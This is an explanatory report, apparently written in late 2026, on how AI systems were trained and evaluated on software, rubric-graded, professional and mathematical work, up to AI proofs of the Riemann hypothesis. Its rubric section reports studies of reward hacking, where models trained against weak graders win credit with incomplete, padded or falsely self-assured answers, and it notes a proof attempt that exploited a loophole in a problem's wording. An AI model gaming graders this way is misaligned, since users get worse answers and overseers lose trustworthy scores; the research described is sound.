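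By mid-2026 models were doing a large part of this work for software. Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to public code) and kept about 4.87 million with suitable tests and descriptions. An agent then set up a working copy of each project. Each task was to make the proposed change, and the tests had to fail without it and pass with it. Zhang and colleagues similarly drew on 100,000 pull requests from 10,000 projects.

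This happened sooner than Greenblatt's estimate might suggest, but the job was easier than the one he had in mind. Human programmers had already chosen the problem, solved it and usually written the tests. Microsoft AI's team also discarded science questions that had no checkable answer and rewrote proofs as questions with definite answers. Mass production has worked best where people left a record of finished, checkable work. Developers were trying other graders for other kinds of work.

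Greenblatt expected progress to stay on trend, reaching a 50% horizon of one month in about three years. That implies a doubling roughly every six and a half months. At that rate, METR's estimate would have risen from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The actual estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but it was too uncertain to clearly contradict his forecast.

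### Learning on the job

In December 2025 Patel argued that the demand for environments was evidence against forecasts of short timelines. Companies were paying to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Human employees don't need to rehearse every program before starting a job, because people learn from feedback as they work. Patel reasoned that preparing so many skills in advance would be pointless if models were about to learn this way, and that if they weren't, they would remain unable to do most jobs, which involve judgments specific to one workplace.

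One reply is that a company has to teach a skill only once, and every copy of the model then has it. This makes even very inefficient training worthwhile for common tasks such as using a spreadsheet. Copying helps less with knowledge that only one laboratory has, and least with research, where a worker discovers much of what they need to know during the project.

Agents can carry some of that knowledge in text. When a conversation gets too long, the software around the model replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Wang and colleagues included these summaries in their training, so the model could learn to write ones that help it succeed. The agent can then use what it discovered hours earlier, if the summary preserved it. But compaction doesn't change the model's parameters, so the agent doesn't gain skill from practice as a person does.

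In continual learning, a model's parameters keep changing with experience, and new training can damage old abilities. When Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma to imitate worked math solutions, it got worse in every other area they tested. Reinforcement learning generally did less damage, and they cite earlier work that attributes this largely to training on the model's own attempts. That is encouraging, since a working agent produces such attempts all day. But they still found forgetting after reinforcement learning, and they tested one round of training on a fixed set of problems, which is a much easier test than months of varied work.

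Patel had predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that models would take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do. The training methods published in late 2026 fit the second prediction, since they still teach models skills in advance and rely on text for memory. But models could by then do much longer tasks without learning on the job, which he had considered essential, and in November 2026 he changed his forecasts to much earlier dates.

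## From July 2025: work without a single right answer

Toner had asked how far developers could extend automatic grading of hard tasks beyond mathematics and code. From mid-2025, many researchers tried to do this with rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular request. Others measured whether AI was useful in ordinary professional work, where a client or colleague decides if the result is good enough.

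### Turning a rubric into a reward

A rubric splits a judgment of quality into smaller questions that have yes-or-no answers. In the basic version, an expert lists the criteria and gives each one a weight. The model in training writes an answer, and a second model, the grader, decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then uses this score as the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, whether the answer matches the answer key.

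Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The table uses Gunjal and colleagues' weights for essential, important and optional criteria and for common mistakes.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer, careless grader | Long answer, careful grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause bleeding | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
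| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Makes no false medical claims | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The long answer also claims that taking the drugs a few hours apart removes the risk, which is false. If the grader misses this error, the worse answer gets the higher score, and training makes answers like it more common. Reward hacking is possible even when the grader makes no mistakes. This rubric doesn't penalize length, so a model can bury the important warning under pages of minor ones without losing points.

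### Gains on medical and science questions

Experts' time is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 40,000 medical and science questions. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best version scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on simple marks out of ten.

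The team also tested whether the training transferred to a different format, the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The rubric-trained model beat the same alternative by 7%. In both tests, results were best when the grader saw the rubric and chose an overall mark, instead of adding up the weights.

In a separate experiment, a model trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench. The score was about the same, 35.9%, with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, but only 32.0% with rubrics it wrote without them. Models can therefore write useful rubrics when someone already has a good answer, which is rarely the case in new research.

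One weakness of the HealthBench result is that GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test. The model may have learned partly to satisfy that grader.

### Higher scores, worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility with a similar model. They used either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, then had three frontier models check the same answers. At each stage of training, they took the criteria that the grader newly marked as met and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

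Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or merely covered roughly the right topic.

Better grading didn't solve the problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

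A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The experiment used a small model, one run per setting and AI judges, but other work found a similar pattern. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on clinical consultations raised coverage of the relevant points by 5 percentage points and lowered the answers' appropriateness by 28.

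*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that models can also earn credit just by claiming that their answers are correct. Late in one run, 41.2% of the prompts had full marks for all eight answers in the group. When that happens, the rubric gives GRPO no training signal, even if the answers are still poor.

Developers can watch for these problems during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this by grading answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. A growing gap between the two scores is a sign of reward hacking. But a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use as a check.

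### Training models to plan research

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, applied the method to writing research plans, a more open-ended task. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan to reach each goal. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write the plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them. The copy could grade them because it saw the criteria, which the model in training did not. It also checked each part of a plan for general faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. The team limited plans to 750 words because they became much longer without a limit.

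Twenty-five machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and its average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They found its plans more rigorous but less practical, and they won only 36.4% of the comparisons on feasibility.

Training on one field also helped in others. A model trained only on medical papers scored 15% higher than the original model when writing research plans for machine learning goals, and 17.5% higher for goals from eight quantitative subjects, including physics and economics. Three frontier models graded these plans, and in the machine learning study their judgments agreed only modestly with the experts'. Nobody carried out the plans, and since every task was to write one, the results don't show whether the training helps with other kinds of work.

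These results are more encouraging than those of Mahmoud and colleagues, perhaps because of the word limit, the checks for general faults and early stopping. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising, but scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, began to diverge from them. The team used the version from step 100.

Developers can also train graders that don't need rubrics. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, built one for questions that a model answers from search results. It checks whether each sentence matches the source and then whether the sentence is true. If a source gives 1949 as the publication date of *1984*, an answer saying that Orwell wrote the novel in 1949 may seem well supported, but he wrote it in 1948. Training with this grader made answers up to 30.3% more correct, even though the grader was poor at finding false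 sentences. It scored only 0.34 on a scale where 1 means no missed errors and no false alarms.

Rubrics can also be useful for checkable tasks, for example to penalize faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that one project got better results by using automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones than by using either method alone.

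### METR's trial with experienced programmers

METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 to find out whether AI tools helped with real work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because they defined each task before knowing whether they could use AI, they could not appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

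Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

This doesn't contradict METR's time horizons. The tasks took about two hours on average for people who knew the code very well. If newcomers were slower by the same factor as on METR's own code, a typical task would take them 10 to 36 hours, far beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. METR (2025) worried that people would take the result to mean that AI tools were useless in general.

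The programmers' mistaken impression is also important, because much of the evidence about AI's usefulness comes from people's own estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

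METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks the real speedup was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even when METR paid them to. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Some participants worked on something else while their agents ran, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

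Both trials measured how much AI helps a programmer who stays in charge. Whether it can produce the finished work is a separate question.

### GDPval and the cost of checking

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI's finished work with that of professionals. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. A task takes a person about seven hours on average and may require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a video.

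For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. These judgments are partly subjective, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by trying the model first, reviewing its work and redoing the task if the work wasn't good enough:

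expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert would take alone, and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. The team set w to the share of tasks on which the model beat the professional.

| Model | w | Expected time | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | About 465 minutes | 0.87 times |
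| GPT-5 | 39.0% | About 360 minutes | 1.12 times |

At these review times, the model saves time only if its work is good enough on more than about 28% of tasks. Below that, reviewing failed work takes more time than the successes save, which may also be part of what happened in METR's first trial. But even a model that always succeeded would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because each review would still take 109 minutes. To save more time, people would have to check less, which is risky while some failures are serious. Experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 results that lost to the professional's as catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis.

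Agents can do some of the checking themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 detailed instructions to inspect its files before submitting them. It then looked at images of its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The instructions and other changes to the setup together raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

Newer models have not always done better at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version of GDPval, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and may have stopped too soon.

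### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses larger projects and a stricter standard. It has 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them for clients. The work includes architecture, animation, product design, audio production and data analysis. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

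An agent receives the original brief and files and works without help. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that work could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, although the team expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

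In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were obvious. About 18% of the agents' submissions included corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, for example an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Agents often could not check their own work, especially when this meant looking at a 3D model or playing a game.

The rate rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models in July, and The Decoder reported their scores. The November figures are from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

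| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best automation rate rose about sixteenfold in 13 months, even though no program can decide whether a client would accept an animation or a floor plan. This is strong evidence against Ruthenis's prediction that models would improve little where results are hard to verify.

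The reasons for the rise are less clear. The July results came partly from better software for running the agents. Companies may also have trained their models on similar projects, using rubrics or other graders. A program could have caught many of the failures in 2025, such as corrupted files or videos of the wrong length, so some of the progress may have come from fixing the parts of open-ended work that a program can check.

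### What a finished project shows about autonomy

An agent that passes one of these tests has planned and completed a project without human guidance, and an independent judge has accepted the result. That covers much of what autonomous intellectual work requires, but people still do some important parts.

One of these is deciding what to make. In the Remote Labor Index, the brief and files come from someone who has already finished the project, so they contain everything the work requires. In GDPval, experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want until they see a draft, but the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client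 or working in a team. For such reasons, Brand and Burnham (2026) concluded in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

At an automation rate of 41.3%, nearly six in ten projects still fail, and a client who can't tell which ones has to check them all. An agent working alone would need to recognize its own failures and either fix them or ask for help. The automation rate doesn't measure this ability, because submitting bad work and admitting that the work couldn't be finished both count as failures.

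Finally, nobody has to use the result over time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each decision. That is long enough to notice a missing file or an ugly design, but not to discover that a program is hard to modify or that a part breaks after a month of use. The benchmark also leaves out work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

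Such delayed problems appear to matter in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 the developers were still getting more done individually, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. The data don't prove that AI caused the extra problems, since teams may have changed in other ways too.

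## July 2025 to December 2026: from competition mathematics to open conjectures

A program can check a formal mathematical proof completely, which it can't do for client work. Reasoning models have also advanced furthest in mathematics. In July 2025 they reached gold-medal scores in a contest for high-school students. By the end of November 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

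### Gold medals at the 2025 Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad attempt three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. They write full proofs, and graders mark each one out of seven. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Vatter notes in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* that this tied them for 27th place with 46 students who had also failed on the very hard sixth problem. That problem was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover all but exactly one square in every row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid.

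Google DeepMind had reached silver-medal level a year earlier, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the system spent up to three days on some of them. The 2025 models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the time limit. Checking the final answer doesn't establish that a proof is correct, so the training had to go beyond matching answers. Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning on theorem proving, had the model follow several lines of reasoning in parallel, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning, more computation per problem and new methods, which it did not describe, for tasks that are hard to verify.

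The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. Nobody helped the models during the exam, but the problem setters already knew that each problem had a solution short enough to find in a few hours. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* argued that the way the models got their answers showed why people are still needed.

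### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, some with small cash prizes. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website, and AI companies began using the list as a test. The problems vary widely in difficulty. Experts have tried and failed for decades to solve some of them, while others have had little attention.

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that "open" on his website meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. The search was useful because some of the papers were obscure, but GPT-5 had not discovered any of the solutions itself.

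Proof checkers could not prevent systems from solving an easier problem than the one intended. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, took about six hours to prove one of the listed statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The listed version was easier than the one that had interested mathematicians. In January 2026 Aristotle and GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728, on when one product of factorials divides another. Their first attempt had relied on a loophole in the wording, so people explained what Erdős had probably meant. The mathematician Terence Tao judged the final solution more or less autonomous and knew of no earlier one, although similar results existed.

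A group of mathematicians set up a test called First Proof to avoid these difficulties. They chose ten lemmas, minor theorems used to prove larger ones, from their own unpublished research, so no model could find the answers in a paper. Scientific American compared them to problems a mathematician might give a talented graduate student. In the first round, in early 2026, AI systems solved some of the ten without human help, but none came close to solving them all. By June the best model got six or seven of a second batch of ten basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

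### The unit distance problem and what followed

Three weeks before that June report, an OpenAI model settled a much harder question. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with neighbors one unit apart has 180 such pairs. If the grid is shrunk so that points a chess knight's move apart are one unit apart, the number rises to 288. With larger grids and better-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

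The model disproved the conjecture. Noga Alon of Princeton called the result a "spectacular solution" in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). Pearls and Irritations' *Is AI really as a good as a pure mathematician?*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the prompt was just the statement of the problem. If so, people chose the problem but gave no hint about how to solve it or whether the conjecture was true.

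Larger results followed within months. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the sequence:

- In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It asks whether the equations for the flow of a fluid can break down when the motion starts out smooth.
- In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, which mathematicians nicknamed "The Drop."
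- On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes. They had been working on a rival proof when OpenAI released its own.

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger but in an irregular way. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied them through the zeta function:

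ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … 

This sum also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p, so the function carries information about primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers for which the sum has no value. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the function equals zero have a real part between 0 and 1. Riemann conjectured that this real part is always 1/2.

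The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of primes can stray from a smooth formula for it. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to one trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error for any large x is less than (√x × ln x) / (8π), or about 1.1 million in this example. Computers can check this limit for individual values of x, but only a proof can establish it for all of them. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, February 2026) surveys 165 years of attempts, none of which had produced a proof.

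In August, Claude made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, which some people mistook for a full proof of the hypothesis (Howlett, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*). AI then proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur, but not that they all lie on its center line. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had worked through the proof.

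*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge described his work with Claude. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated 20 times, there can be at most 1,000/20 = 50 solutions.

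A polynomial's derivatives reveal its repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so mathematicians had no obvious way to apply the method to them. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then took over much of the work. To imitate the repeated zeros, it proposed a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X lifts. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that there had been tens of such moments.

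Alpöge's timeline begins on October 6, with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov's method, and ends on November 16, with a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends the Riemann Hypothesis to a wider family of functions. The work after OpenAI's announcement took at most 41 days, although he and Claude had already been working together for months. In March, Tao had said that a proof would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's description fits the second possibility, but he is an Anthropic employee describing his own result, and other experts must still establish which ideas were new.

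### How to check 17 million lines

Alpöge released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that an attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

Lean accepts a step only if it follows logically from the definitions and from what the file has already proved. A valid Lean proof can still mislead people if it proves the wrong statement, as the Erdős problems had shown. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day:

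1. **Is the statement correct?** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file of raw proof steps.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's final theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
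4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

The checkers worked from the raw steps alone, so hidden code in the original files could not have affected their results. Most published proofs never receive checking this strong. It shows that the hypothesis is true but not why, and KIberblick noted at the time that nobody had yet understood the proof. Mathematicians began trying to understand it at once. On December 1 hundreds of them filled a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

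### Quantum speedups, cheap networks and class groups

AI settled at least three other long-standing questions between early November and early December.

**The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture** concerns how much faster quantum computers can be at answering yes-or-no questions about a long list of bits. If a quantum program reads the list T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial f in the bits, of degree d at most 2T. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if f varies noticeably from one list to another, then at least one bit has a noticeable influence on it:

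largest influence of any bit ≥ (variance of f / d)^C, for some fixed number C

The influence of a bit is the average squared change in f when that bit flips. Suppose f is the average of 100 bits. Flipping a bit changes f by 0.01, so each bit's influence is 0.0001. But the variance of f is also small, at 0.0025, so this example doesn't contradict the conjecture.

The conjecture implies that an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum program on most lists. The computer reads the most influential bit, puts its value into f, and repeats this with the most influential remaining bit until f hardly varies. The number of reads grows only as a power of T, so the quantum program can't have an exponential advantage on most lists. It can still have one on lists with special structure, which the best-known quantum algorithms use.

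The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system running an Anthropic model that was not public. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

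A **minimum spanning tree** is the cheapest way to connect a set of points, such as towns that need a power line, given the cost of each possible link. The obvious method sorts the links by cost and adds them from cheapest to most expensive, skipping any that would close a loop. Sorting makes this method slightly slower than linear time, in which doubling the number of links doubles the work. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had known a linear-time method that uses random choices, but not one that works without them.

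Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one in November. Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention." They verified, simplified and clarified the result. The result matters mainly for theory, because earlier methods were already so close to linear that the difference is negligible in practice.

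**The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture** is about number systems in which factorization can fail to be unique. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 factors only as 2 × 3. If the system includes √−5, 6 also equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. An object called the class group measures how badly unique factorization fails. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible class group should appear. For systems built by adding the square root of a negative number, for example, they predicted that the size of the class group is divisible by 3 about 44% of the time.

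On December 2, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the conjecture. According to Radar Digital (2026), a team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

### Who did what

| Result | Who posed it, and who set AI to work on it | What people contributed | How long it took | Who checked it |
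|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann; Alpöge | Alpöge chose the ideas to combine and the setting | At most 41 days after OpenAI's related result | Dozens of people, with several proof checkers |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Aaronson and Ambainis; Physical Superintelligence | The company built and ran the research system | Third day of a run | Lean, and experts who read the proof |
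| Linear-time spanning trees | A classic problem; Khanna, Putterman and Song | Very little of the main idea; the authors simplified and explained it | Unclear | The authors |
| One case of Cohen–Lenstra | Cohen and Lenstra; Google DeepMind | Pagano guided the agents | Unclear | A computer, for the main theorems |

People posed all four problems, and had known for years that they were important. How much people helped during the work varied widely. Alpöge's part was substantial, since an attempt built on the wrong combination of ideas might have failed. Khanna, Putterman and Song gave their model little intellectual help, so their result is better evidence of autonomy than the Riemann proof, even though the problem is less famous. The Aaronson–Ambainis result adds a clear record of a system working for days on a single hard problem.

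These descriptions come mostly from people with a stake in the result, and "guided" can mean anything from suggesting a topic to correcting every step. The logs of the runs would show more reliably than any summary how much guidance the model received, because they would record every hint and abandoned attempt.

It can also be hard to tell how close people already were to a result. In 2026 an internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for several standard problems, including deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. One of the two experts who wrote up the proof recognized its approach from a student's unpublished notes. The two of them had tried it on a few examples without success. The expert later reported that two short prompts to a public Claude model, with those notes and two papers attached, would have been enough to get the result. A reader could not learn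 this history from the proof or from its Lean certificate, if it has one.

### Easy to check, hard to find

A computer can check even an enormous proof, but checking gives little guidance on how to find one. Ruthenis had doubted that models would learn to choose the right intermediate steps, while Kokotajlo expected them to learn this indirectly by training on longer problems.

The late 2026 proofs support Kokotajlo's view on this point. Claude suggested trying √X theta lifts, an idea Lean could not have supplied, and the spanning-tree algorithm needed a new idea of the same kind. This is a form of research judgment, the ability to choose promising directions before clear feedback arrives. However, it is judgment about how to reach a goal someone else has set, and a failed attempt in mathematics usually costs far less than a failed laboratory experiment or training run.

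Success rates are also hard to estimate when failed attempts take little effort. If a company tries AI on thousands of open problems and publishes only what it solves, outsiders don't see the failures. The 706 results that OpenAI released in October are impressive, but outsiders can't tell from them how likely its model is to solve a problem that a mathematician picks in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it for decades as the result to watch for. Nobody could have chosen it afterward because it suited AI. That makes it much stronger evidence than a long list of lesser-known problems, although it is still a single success.

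Models have had less dramatic results in ordinary research. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), who works at Université Paris Cité, describes using them to look for references, find counterexamples and attempt proofs. He found them useful but wrote in October that they still needed considerable supervision. When a model produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find mistakes in it, then reads it critically himself. Agreement among the models doesn't show that the argument is correct, because they can share the same errors. A formal proof avoids this problem, but mathematicians never formalize most of their everyday arguments. Idrissi used public models, while several of the largest results came from internal ones.

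Wyeth said in 2025 that he would accept a proof of any open conjecture that nobody had constructed for an AI to prove. There were hundreds of such proofs by the end of 2026, so the question is settled by his standard. They do not show whether the same abilities extend to work without a proof checker. Williams considers it possible that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

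### Solving and understanding

On September 11, a week after the Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accepted that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields, but they objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. In their view, mathematicians pursue a famous problem because solving it has always required new insight, which others then discuss and simplify over many years until a student can learn it from a textbook. They consider the solution only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They argued that when an AI produces solutions quickly, without explaining its methods or crediting earlier work, solving a problem no longer brings that understanding.

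More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week. Gowers, a Fields medalist, did not sign it, and he explained his decision in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). The essay opens with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which is a good example of what people can gain from a problem they don't solve.

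*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) presents replies from two critics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding changes. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no single person can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. In his view, they could use a formally verified AI proof the same way. He also thinks it would be a discovery in itself if famous problems turned out to be easy for a machine with enough computation.

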